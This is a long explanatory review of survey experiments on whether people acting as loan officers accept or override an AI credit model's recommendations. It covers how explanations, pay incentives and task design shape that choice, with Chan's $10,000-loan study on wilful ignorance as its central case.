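# Survey experiments on whether people follow an AI's loan advice when its reasons are hidden

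## The decision under study and the terms used for it

Researchers use survey experiments on AI loan advice to find out how people treat a credit model's verdict when the final decision is theirs. Each participant plays a loan officer. A typical screen might show a borrower who earns $48,000 a year, has held the current job for fourteen months and wants to borrow $9,000. Below these facts, the screen shows an AI system's verdict, "High risk: reject", without explaining how the system reached it. The participant clicks "Approve" or "Reject", perhaps with a payment that depends on the choice, and then moves on to the next borrower.

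The AI's verdict on the loan is its recommendation. "Accept" and "override" refer to this recommendation, not to the loan, so on this screen pressing "Reject" accepts the recommendation and pressing "Approve" overrides it. Reliance is the probability that a participant decides as the AI recommends. High reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that the participant should override, and under-reliance means overriding recommendations that the participant should accept. A researcher can't identify either from the click alone without knowing whether the recommendation should have been followed.

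### From a borrower's file to a verdict

A borrower defaults by failing to repay as agreed, and default risk is the probability of that happening. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but lenders have records of past loans that show what was known about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. A credit model is a rule fitted to such records.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest kinds. It gives each borrower feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

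p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × months employed + b₃ × loan amount))

The value p is the model's prediction for this borrower. Fitting the model means choosing the weights (the b's) so that the values of p agree as closely as possible with who did and did not default in the past. If b₁ is negative, for instance, a higher income lowers p.

A prediction becomes a recommendation only when someone sets a cutoff. Suppose the $9,000 loan would earn the lender $900 if repaid and cost it $5,100 on default. If p is the probability of default, lending makes money on average when 900 × (1 − p) is greater than 5,100 × p, which means p must be below 15%. A borrower with a predicted risk of 25% is above that cutoff and gets the label "high risk", although three out of four such borrowers would repay if the predictions are accurate. A participant in these experiments who takes "high risk" to mean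 "will default" has therefore misunderstood the label. An override that ends in a repaid loan is also weak evidence that the override was wise, since most of the rejected borrowers would have repaid anyway.

### Two ways for the reasons to stay hidden

With three features and three weights, anyone can see why the estimate came out high. Other models are much harder to read. A common type adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, so the effect of a short employment history depends on the income, the loan amount and everything else in the file. This complexity hides the reasons from everybody, including an analyst with full access to the model. The analyst could trace one borrower through every tree and still have no short explanation of why the estimate for that borrower was 25%.

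In other cases an explanation exists, but someone withholds it. A software vendor may treat the model's workings as a trade secret, or the bank's system may display only the score. In an experiment, the researcher shows the explanation to only some participants.

The term "opaque model" covers both a model whose explanation the researcher withholds and a model too complex to read, because the participant sees the same screen, without reasons, in either case. The difference affects what an experiment can test. If the researcher is withholding an explanation, they can show it to other participants and compare the two groups' decisions to measure its effect. If the model is too complex to read, the researcher can only add a simplified description of its reasoning, computed after the fact.

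SHAP and LIME are the two best-known methods for computing such an explanation. Both are feature-based, meaning they report which borrower features moved the prediction, in which direction and by how much. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Here the players are the borrower's features, and the payoff is the gap between this borrower's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP measures how much the prediction shifts when a feature is added to the others, and averages that shift over every order in which the features could be added. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the gap. For example, if the average predicted risk is 12% and this borrower's is 25%, SHAP might attribute +9 percentage points to the short employment, +6 to the size of the loan and −2 to the income. LIME generates many slightly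 altered copies of the borrower's file, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. The two methods can give different explanations for the same borrower.

Both describe the model rather than the borrower's true prospects. The +9 for short employment means that this model raises its estimate when it receives "fourteen months" as an input. It does not show that fourteen months in a job makes this person more likely to default, or that 25% is the right figure. If past lending data gave the model a distorted weight, an accurate explanation will include that distorted weight. So an explanation helps a participant judge a recommendation only when the participant has something to check it against, such as a note in the file that the borrower changed jobs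 for a promotion, or a conviction that some feature, such as sex, should not affect a credit decision.

### The experimental terms

A survey experiment is an online questionnaire that contains a randomised experiment. The software randomly assigns each participant to one of several versions, called arms. Participants in one arm might see the recommendation alone, while those in another see it with a SHAP explanation. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, financial knowledge, attitude to AI and everything else. If reliance differs between the arms by more than chance would plausibly produce, the explanation caused the difference. Researchers can also randomise how participants are paid. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) tied the bonus to the repayment of real $10,000 loans in one arm but not in the other.

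A choice is incentivised when the participant's pay depends partly on the decisions made or on their outcomes. Economists tend to insist on this, because a participant who merely says "I would reject" has no money at stake. Research on human-AI decisions has been less strict. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies, from literature up to November 2023, in which online crowd workers made decisions with AI assistance. Of the 88 papers that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a base payment. If those descriptions are complete, participants in nearly half of these studies earned the same for careful decisions as for random clicking. Kaur and colleagues also raise a problem with bonuses. Crowd workers take part mainly for the money, so the payment can replace the stakes that the task is meant to simulate as their motive. A participant may therefore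 be thinking about a small bonus, rather than the bank's losses, the customer and the next performance review, as a loan officer would.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have named several tendencies in how people respond to machine advice, and it is easy to run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Research on it goes back to studies of aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes a weak form, in which users follow the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. If the AI advises rejecting a loan, a participant with the weak form presses "Reject" without reading the borrower's file,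 while one with the strong form reads it, finds good grounds for approval and still presses "Reject". The data show the same click for both, and also for a participant without automation bias who weighs the file carefully and concludes that a model fitted to thousands of past loans is probably the better guide.

The evidence that showing people a model's reasons reduces over-reliance is poor. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Putting more effort into checking recommendations did make people less complacent about wrong ones. Participants in experiments with hidden reasons may over-rely on the model because it is opaque, and an explanation might help them rely on it more sensibly, but an experiment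 has to demonstrate this.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms even when they do better than people. Dietvorst and colleagues published the founding study in 2015. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), it found that decision makers avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgment. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), drawing on that work, defines it as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person, often with little or no insight into how the algorithm works.

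These results conflict less than their names suggest. The aversion in the 2015 study set in after people had seen the algorithm fail, which a participant using a loan model for the first time has not. An experiment that reveals after each decision whether the borrower repaid could produce aversion where the same experiment without feedback would not. Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that aversion was also stronger for subjective tasks, which seem to call for human insight. Predicting repayment from income and employment looks fairly objective, but a participant who believes that lending is about judging character may not see it that way.

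Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments on consumers. They found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. This is small by the usual conventions. Their meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, also found that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years for judgments of an AI's performance or competence, and that effects of all kinds were smaller in more realistic studies. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which tried to reconcile findings of aversion and appreciation. It tested the idea that people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Much of this work concerns people's preferences, and choosing a service as a consumer differs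 from vetting a stranger's loan for pay. I therefore don't expect it to settle which way participants lean in a loan experiment.

Algorithm appreciation is also a comparison between sources, so measuring it requires an arm in which the same advice comes from a human. Loan experiments often lack this arm. If all the advice comes from an AI, participants who accept 90% of it have shown high reliance but not necessarily algorithm appreciation, since they might have accepted 90% from a human colleague as well.

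### Why lenders and regulators care

A lender that pays a person to review a model's loan decisions gets better decisions only if that person's overrides prevent more mistakes than they introduce. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts credit approvals among the decisions that organisations increasingly automate. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Its list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight.

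European law nevertheless relies on such a human. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes credit scoring among its examples of these systems, such as a score built from a person's payment behaviour and income to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. This is close to the loan screen above, with a bank employee in the participant's role.

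Article 14 of the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it in any particular situation, and remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article explicitly names this tendency automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses as an attempt to de-bias human oversight through law. An accept-or-override experiment reproduces part of this oversight arrangement, since every participant can override the advice and the researcher varies how much information they have for interpreting it. Article 14 rests on the assumption that people can use the power to override well, but whether they do is an empirical question.

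The requirement does not yet apply to credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 so that the rules for this class of high-risk system apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private bank that puts a scoring model into service in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

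## One experiment from start to finish: Chan's study with real $10,000 loans

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people who use an AI's predictions also want to know the reasons behind them. His participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on the loan applications of two real borrowers. For some participants, the decision that paid best might also be discriminatory. This account relies on Chan's registrations of the experiment, the abstract of his 2026 paper and other people's summaries of that paper, so figures from the summaries are second-hand.

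### What a participant goes through

Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, a website where people complete research studies for pay, and to analyse only those who passed checks that they were human and had understood the task. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that he recruited 2,512. Participants learn that the software may select their response at random, in which case their answers alone will determine whether the lender approves the loans. Most responses presumably never affect a borrower, but participants can't know in advance whether theirs will.

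Half of the participants are on neutral pay and half on lender-aligned pay. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a third-party summary of the paper, the neutral group gets a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the lender-aligned group gets a bonus of $1.00 that depends on repayment.

Rand describes the two borrowers as unemployed people who have each asked for $10,000 to cover living expenses. The participant sees their income, race, gender and family size, and then the AI's predictions. The AI gives one borrower less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%, and it recommends funding only the first.

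In most arms, participants can now ask for an explanation. Those who ask get one of three versions at random. The first vaguely describes how a neural network (a model built from many layers of weighted sums, too complex to interpret directly) predicts risk. The second adds SHAP values for the high-risk borrower's financial features. The third also includes SHAP values for race and gender, so participants can see that these raised the borrower's predicted risk.

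Then comes the loan decision. The participant approves either the low-risk borrower's loan alone or both loans.

In the final stage, the participant judges someone else, a decision-maker who made what Chan calls a "selfish" choice. The participant can pay to reduce that person's bonus, at one cent per dollar removed, up to the full $10. Each participant does this for three scenarios: the decision-maker knew that the AI took race into account, did not know, or chose not to find out.

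### The arms

Chan varied five things in the main experiment, most of them independently of one another.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pay | Neutral; lender-aligned |
| How the two borrowers visibly differ | Race and gender; an odd or even phone number |
| Access to the prediction | Automatic; optional |
| Access to the explanation | Always; never; optional with no hint; optional with a hint that the AI might use financial factors; optional with a hint that it might use demographics |
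| Content of the explanation | Vague description; description plus financial SHAP values; description plus SHAP values for financial features, race and gender |

Chan randomly assigns some participants to see the explanation and others to go without it, which avoids self-selection. Someone who is already uneasy about the AI's ranking is probably more likely both to open the explanation and to override the ranking. If Chan compared only the people who chose to look with those who didn't, he would mistake some of the effect of that unease for an effect of the explanation.

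Randomising the content helps in the same way. Participants who ask for an explanation can't tell which version they will get, so chance determines which of them learn about race and gender.

About a quarter of participants were to start by deciding whether to see the prediction. If a participant declines, approving one loan means approving a randomly chosen borrower. That participant has no recommendation to accept, so a count of accepted recommendations should exclude them.

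### What approving both loans means

In this experiment, participants accept the AI's recommendation by approving one loan and override it by approving both. They cannot fund only the high-risk borrower or turn both down, so their choice cannot show that they think the AI ranked the two borrowers in the wrong order or that both loans are bad.

Participants may also override the AI even when they believe its prediction. A participant may be quite sure that the second borrower will default and still approve the loan, because an unemployed applicant needs the money and the lender can bear the loss, or because penalising someone for their race is wrong regardless of its effect on accuracy. On neutral pay, the participant's bonus stays at 50 cents either way.

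Chan has some evidence that beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not cause the overrides. He paid participants for estimating future performance, and Altiorem reports that the effect of the explanations on loan decisions did not change when he controlled for those estimates. The estimates are noisy, so the control is imperfect, but the result is consistent with people overriding the AI because they objected to how it reached its prediction, even though they still believed the prediction.

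Chan registered two primary outcomes before the experiment, which were whether participants want to see the explanation and whether they want to see the prediction. Researchers name primary outcomes in advance so that they can't later promote whichever result looks best. Chan listed reliance, meaning whether participants accept or override the AI, as a secondary outcome, along with the punishment decisions and the results of a separate experiment on paying for explanations.

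Chan changed the loan decision shortly before the experiment began. In March 2025 he planned to have participants divide a single $10,000 loan, either 90% to the low-risk borrower and 10% to the high-risk one, or half to each. An override would then have taken $4,000 from the low-risk borrower. Under the design he registered in September, the low-risk borrower receives the full $10,000 either way, and only the lender pays for an override. Some people would be generous with a lender's money but hesitate to take money from another unemployed applicant, so the two designs could produce quite different override rates.

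The published accounts disagree about which version participants saw. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes dividing one interest-free loan between two borrowers, and Altiorem mentions a shift toward "equal allocation". Rand describes approving one loan or both, as does the registration, which Chan last updated on 2 September 2025, the day before the trial's listed start date. It is therefore very likely that Chan ran the version with one or both loans approved and that the other wording was left over from earlier drafts.

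### Who looked, and who overrode

About 80% of participants who had the choice asked to see the AI's risk scores, and about 45% asked to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Even people with no moral qualms might want the score and skip the explanation. The score is short and shows which borrower will probably repay. An explanation takes longer to read and can add little to a prediction that one borrower is nine times as likely to default as the other.

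Chan (2026) reports in *Preference for Explainable AI* that participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought predictions but avoided explanations. If the bonus had only made people more careful, they should have wanted more of both.

Altiorem reports a difference in avoidance of 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. The Harvard institute reports a gap of about 10 points in one condition, where Chan pointed out that the AI could be audited for fairness. For 8.8 points to equal 19.5%, the base must be about 45%, which fits the share of participants who opened the explanation better than the share who skipped it. Most likely, about 45% of neutrally paid participants opened the explanation, compared with about 36% of lender-aligned ones. That is a noticeable effect for a one-dollar bonus, but more than half of the neutral group skipped the explanation too.

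Chan found that participants were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation when explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that about 18% of the comparison group overrode the AI, compared with about 26% of those who learned of the penalty. If so, roughly three-quarters of those who learned of the penalty still accepted the recommendation.

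Their acceptance has several possible explanations. Some may have thought the penalty was statistically justified, some may have wanted the dollar, and others may have felt that a borrower with a 90% chance of default shouldn't get a loan, regardless of how the AI arrived at that number.

### Moral wiggle room

Chan interprets skipping explanations under lender-aligned pay as wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information because it would make a tempting choice harder to justify. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the standard experiment on wilful ignorance.

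In their game, one participant chooses between two options. Option A pays the chooser $6 and option B pays $5. Each option also pays a second participant, the recipient, either $1 or $5, and the chooser does not know which option is better for the recipient. There are two possibilities:

- The interests conflict. A pays the recipient $1 and B pays $5, so the chooser has to give up a dollar to be fair.
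- The interests agree. A pays the recipient $5 and B pays $1, so the selfish option is also the kind one.

The chooser can find out which of these is true by clicking a button, for free. Anyone who cares about the recipient should click, yet 44% did not (Grossman and Hua, 2025, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*). Participants were also less generous when they could remain ignorant than in a baseline where they knew the consequences from the start. Dana and colleagues used the term "moral wiggle room" for the freedom this uncertainty gives people to act selfishly. They concluded that many people who act fairly in the baseline do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

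The basic finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Across 14 studies, Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%.

Chan's experiment has a similar structure. Under lender-aligned pay, approving only the low-risk loan pays more, and opening the explanation is like clicking the button. Participants who read that race counted against the second borrower must either accept the recommendation knowing this or override it and risk the bonus. Skipping the explanation lets them accept the recommendation and tell themselves they were following the risk scores.

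But people leave buttons unclicked for many reasons. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much of the ignorance in this game comes from a wish to protect one's image. They added a control condition in which the chooser's payoff goes to a third person. The information then can't reveal a conflict between fairness and the chooser's own money, so concern for their image gives them no reason to avoid it. In the first of six studies, 67% avoided the information in the ordinary game and about 54% still avoided it in the control condition, so image concerns explained about 19% of the avoidance. This figure ranged from 14% to 34% across the six studies. Laziness, inattention, confusion and a reluctance to trade one stranger's interests against another's may explain the rest.

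Chan's neutral group resembles that control condition, because its participants lose nothing by learning about the penalty and overriding the AI. If the neutral group skipped explanations about 55% of the time and the lender-aligned group about 64%, then the pay rule accounts for roughly a seventh of the skipping in the lender-aligned group, which is at the low end of Exley and Kessler's range. The comparison is rough, since Exley and Kessler changed only who received the money, while Chan's two groups also differ in the size of the bonus and in whether it is certain. Still, wilful ignorance for the sake of a bonus can explain only a small part of why Chan's participants skipped the explanations.

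Effort probably explains a good deal more of the avoidance. When Exley and Kessler required participants to decide whether to reveal the information before choosing an option, avoidance in the ordinary game fell from 65% to 21%. Chan's participants also made an explicit decision about whether to see the explanation, yet more than half skipped it. Chan offered an explanation of a neural network, which sounds harder to take in than the few small dollar amounts hidden in the game.

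A small fee may also have contributed. In the April 2025 registration, Chan specified a one-cent charge for seeing information in any arm, but the charge is missing from the September text. Grossman and Hua note that people avoid information less when it costs less, so even one cent could matter when the bonus is only 50 cents.

### What the phone numbers rule out

Chan used the phone-number arm to check whether lender-aligned participants were specifically avoiding something morally awkward. The pay rules stayed the same, but participants no longer saw the borrowers' race and gender. Instead, they saw that one borrower had an odd phone number and the other an even one, a difference with no moral weight. (The first design used odd and even birth dates.) The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that with this change, the gap in skipping between the two pay groups almost vanished.

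This rules out several more mundane explanations. A repayment bonus might make people hurry or treat anything beyond the risk score as a distraction, but either effect should also appear with phone numbers. The results for the hints are consistent with this, since the gap also shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial.

Indifference is harder to rule out. Neutrally paid participants may open the explanation because they are curious about whether the AI is biased, while lender-aligned participants have already decided to try to earn the dollar and don't care how the AI reached its answer. Pay would then affect whether participants skip the explanation when the borrowers differ in race and gender, but not when they differ in phone numbers, because nobody is curious about phone numbers. Wilful ignorance would produce the same pattern, but it differs from indifference in that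 the explanation would trouble the participant. Exley and Kessler raise the same difficulty about the original game, in which a selfish player may skip the information because they have no use for it.

Requiring lender-aligned participants to see the explanation would help distinguish avoidance from indifference. If they were avoiding information that would have changed their minds, they should override more often when the explanation is compulsory than when it is optional. If they were indifferent, they should override equally often in both cases. Chan's design includes these arms, but Altiorem's 7.4-point figure describes participants in general, so it does not show which is true of the lender-aligned group. Even equal override rates would not fully rule out avoidance, since a person who would take the dollar regardless may still feel better not knowing.

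Chan now describes the phone-number and financial-framing results more cautiously. In his November 2025 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), he wrote that the effect of pay "disappeared" when he framed explanations as financial or hid the demographics. In the 2026 abstract, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, he wrote that it "faded". Moral discomfort would be the main candidate for explaining the whole gap between the pay groups if the effect disappeared, but if it only faded, something else, such as haste, may account for part of the gap.

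The right remedy depends on whether loan officers skip explanations out of wilful ignorance or indifference. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), Chan advises companies not to leave explanations entirely to individual choice when people have incentives not to look. He wants disclosure rules to address the professionals who make the decisions, and employers to train and pay their staff so that they review and document the AI's reasons. If loan officers skip explanations because the contents would trouble them, making the explanations compulsory should change some of their decisions. Indifferent officers would click past a compulsory screen, so an employer would have to change the pay rule instead.

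### Paying to punish

In the punishment stage, participants judged other people who faced the same temptation. Altiorem reports that they cut earnings by 13.3% for lender-aligned decision-makers who had accepted biased recommendations, and that penalties were 51.0% higher for decision-makers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the risk assessment.

Participants paid very little to punish. If the 13.3% refers to the $10 bonus that Chan registered for this stage, the average participant removed $1.33 and paid just over a cent. At that price, the cuts measure disapproval rather than willingness to make sacrifices for fairness. Each participant also judged all three scenarios, so they may have compared them and punished the person who refused to look because that person stood out. Chan could have avoided this by giving each participant only one scenario, but would have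 needed a larger sample.

Altiorem does not specify which group the 51.0% is compared with, and the meaning of the result depends on this. It could be decision-makers who never had a chance to find out that the AI used race, or those who knew and went ahead.

Earlier evidence bears on both possibilities. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let a third party punish the chooser in games similar to the one Dana and colleagues used. When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished wilfully ignorant choosers less than those who had knowingly caused it. The 2013 working paper of the same title reports that they punished wilfully ignorant choosers more when the outcome was not unfair. Refusing to look therefore attracted some blame itself but reduced the blame for doing harm.

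If Chan compared wilfully ignorant people with people who had no chance to know, his result fits this pattern, because participants blamed the refusal to look. If he compared them with people who knew, his result contradicts Bartling and colleagues, because his participants judged wilful ignorance more harshly than knowingly accepting a biased recommendation. In that case, skipping the explanation would be a poor way to escape other people's blame, and the moral wiggle room it provides would have to lie mostly in how loan officers see themselves.

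## Building the loan task and the accept-or-override choice

Chan could ask participants about real applicants because a private lender was willing to act on some of the participants' answers. Researchers without such a partner use records of past loans or invent the borrowers. This choice determines whether they can later tell if a decision was right.

### Where the borrowers come from

With live applicants, the participant's decision affects someone else. But researchers must wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They can therefore pay participants a bonus for approving a borrower who repays, but not for rejecting one who would have defaulted. Real loans are also expensive, so each participant is likely to see very few.

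Past loans avoid both problems because the lender made every loan in the records. If a participant "rejects" one, the researcher can still look up whether the borrower repaid. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used past loans in an experiment whose design later studies borrowed. They gave 732 online participants 40 loans each, drawn at random from 300 that the financial company Lending Club had issued in 2015. Participants estimated each borrower's default risk and earned more the closer their estimates were to the actual outcomes.

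Records of past loans leave out everyone the lender refused, so participants who judge only these loans never see the rejected applicants. Those applicants may include the people whose files most need a second look.

Some data sets classify applicants as creditworthy or not instead of recording whether they repaid. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used such a data set and counted a decision as correct if it matched the classification. Their AI was "wrong" when its advice differed from that classification, and the study doesn't show whether the borrower would have repaid.

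Invented profiles give the researcher the most control. Two borrowers can be identical except for their gender, or a file can contain an obvious fact that the AI has overlooked. The drawback is that the designer decides what the right answer is. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used invented personal-finance scenarios, each with two options better than the rest, and the researchers checked these by hand and with several language models. No real outcome existed, so a bad choice in that study was one that disagreed with the designers' judgment. A researcher who wants to pay participants by outcome can have software draw a default with a stated probability, but participants then know they are betting on a lottery.

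Experimental economists also have a norm against deceiving participants. The usual argument is that people who catch one researcher lying will stop believing the payment rules in everyone else's experiments. Psychologists allow deception if they explain it afterwards. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (2022) describes a consensus against giving false information, with grey areas where a researcher leaves something out or misleads without an explicit lie. According to USC Schaeffer Center's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, reviewers are known to reject papers for any deception, yet they often disagree about what counts as deception. One disputed case is calling an outcome "random" when its probability is 25% or 75%.

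All three kinds of borrower are compatible with this norm. Invented borrowers are fine if the instructions call them invented, and past loans are fine if the instructions don't describe the borrower as waiting for an answer. Problems usually come from what the researcher adds. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, had 175 participants judge 20 past loans each and showed them after each loan whether the borrower had repaid. In one of the five arms, the outcome shown was random. The researchers had a good reason for this: they wanted to check that participants were responding to how well the predictions matched events and not just to the numbers. But if those participants believed the outcomes were real, an economist would call it deception. Several arms also displayed probabilities that the researchers had deliberately shifted, which is closer to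 the grey area. The shifts were meant to offset the way people misjudge probabilities, so a prediction of 80% might appear as 90%.

If a study involves no deception, a simple precaution is to tell participants so explicitly, as *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did in an experiment on donating lottery winnings.

### What the participant can choose

Participants who see one applicant and choose "Approve" or "Reject" can override the AI in two directions. They can approve a borrower the AI would reject, out of sympathy or because they think the risk is overstated, or they can reject a borrower the AI would approve, out of caution. In the $9,000 example from the first section, wrongly rejecting a good borrower loses the lender $900, while wrongly approving a bad one loses it $5,100. A single override rate combines both kinds of override, so I think researchers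 should always report them separately.

With this form, participants can also get a fairly high reliance score without reading anything. If the AI recommends approving 15 of 20 borrowers, a participant who approves everybody accepts 75% of the recommendations.

A choice between two applicants removes that strategy. Exactly one loan gets funded, so a lenient participant and a strict one have the same options, and an override means choosing the borrower the AI ranked lower. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, also used paired applicants. But a participant can't say that both loans are good or that both are bad. If the AI predicts a 25% default risk for one borrower and 40% for the other, accepting its recommendation means funding a loan that the 15% cutoff in the first section would have ruled out.

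Chan's choice between funding one borrower and funding both brings leniency back in, because an override there takes nothing from the favoured borrower.

Researchers can also ask for a graded answer. Green and Chen's participants gave a risk between 0% and 100% in steps of ten, and Nizri and colleagues' participants rated how likely they were to approve on a five-point scale. Graded answers can show influence that a yes-or-no choice would miss. A participant who thinks a borrower has a 60% chance of default and lowers that to 40% after seeing the AI's 10% has taken the prediction into account, but might press "Reject" both times. Nizri and colleagues found that participants' ratings followed the predictions more closely in some arms than in others, even though participants reported about the same trust in the model in every arm except the one with random outcomes. But a rating isn't a lending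 decision, so to count overrides, the researcher has to choose the point on the scale at which "likely to approve" counts as approval.

### Advice at once, or after a first answer

In a one-stage design, the participant sees the borrower's details and the recommendation together and decides once. If the participant accepts, the researcher can't tell whether the recommendation made any difference, because the participant might have reached the same decision alone. In a two-stage design, the participant first decides without advice, then sees the recommendation and can revise the decision.

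He and colleagues' study used the second design. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they read eleven facts about the applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history, and classified the applicant as creditworthy or not. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. At both stages, they also named the three features that mattered most to them and said how confident they were.

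The arms differed in what accompanied the recommendation. Participants in the first arm saw only the recommendation, so this was the opaque-model condition. Those in the second could browse explanations on a dashboard, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the recommendation. Those in the third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. The fourth arm used a chatbot that steered the conversation towards the features the participant had named, and the fifth used one that ran on GPT-4 and answered free-form questions.

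The researchers picked the ten loans so that the AI was wrong on exactly three. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice judged about 60% of loans correctly, so an AI with 70% accuracy was worth consulting but not following blindly. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct final decision.

| Arm | Final decisions matching the AI | Switched to the AI after first disagreeing | Correct final decisions | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden |
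|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 31% | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 57% | 65% | 14% | 15% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 58% | 67% | 10% | 13% |
| Chatbot using the participant's own features | 85% | 57% | 64% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 57% | 63% | 13% | 7% |

He and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. The last two are approximate and calculated from the first three. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a right recommendation always produces an error and overriding a wrong one always corrects an error. The number of each kind of override can therefore be calculated from the accuracy and the share of decisions that matched the recommendation.

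Participants who were given explanations accepted more recommendations and switched more often, but they did not get significantly more loans right. In every arm, participants overrode wrong recommendations at about the same rate as right ones, which means they could barely tell the two apart. Someone who accepted all ten recommendations would have got seven loans right, while the average participant got about six and a half.

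He and colleagues measure cases where switching helps separately from cases where it hurts. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, participants in the recommendation-only arm kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those using the GPT-4 chatbot. These figures are less reliable than they look because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, and anyone whose first answer already matched the AI's mistake had no right answer to keep.

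The researchers suspect that explanations gave participants an illusion of understanding the model. But some participants with explanations may have switched to the AI's answer because they were tired, or because they took the amount of material about it as a sign that the researchers expected them to accept it. Participants in the chatbot arms had to view at least two types of explanation in each conversation, and they spent an average of 45 to 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 minutes for those with the dashboard and 22 for those who saw only the recommendation. The comparison between the GPT-4 arm and the others is weaker because that arm was a follow-up to the original four-arm study.

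In the recommendation-only arm, 74% of decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Without the first answers, a reader couldn't tell how many of those participants had already agreed with the AI. Given the switching rate, a little over 60% of first answers must have matched the recommendation before anyone saw it, if hardly anyone abandoned the AI's answer after first agreeing with it. Most of what looks like reliance in that arm was therefore prior agreement.

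However, asking for a first answer may change the final one. A participant who has pressed "Approve" may stick with it to avoid admitting a mistake or to appear consistent. This anchoring would make the recommendation look less influential than it is when people see it straight away. Offering a second chance might also encourage people to switch, by hinting that the researcher expects a change. And asking for a first answer makes participants look at the borrower's file, so the two-stage design reduces the weak form of automation bias. A researcher who wants to know how often people skip the file should use one stage.

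Green and Chen compared the two designs on the same set of loans. They scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 for repayment), so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75. Participants who saw the AI's prediction immediately averaged 0.802, and those who first answered alone averaged 0.813 after revising. So even if people anchored on their first answers, their final estimates were no worse on average. But the gain was small. About 26% of these loans defaulted, and by my calculation, answering "30%" for every borrower would also have scored about 0.81.

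Green and Chen also found that participants' first answers soon stop being independent of the AI. Participants in the two-stage arm averaged 0.799 on their first answers, before seeing the prediction for that borrower, while a separate group who never saw any predictions averaged 0.757. Participants probably learned from the AI's earlier predictions what a plausible risk looks like. By the tenth loan, their first answers reflect what they have learned from the AI, so a researcher who treats those answers as unaided judgement will understate its influence.

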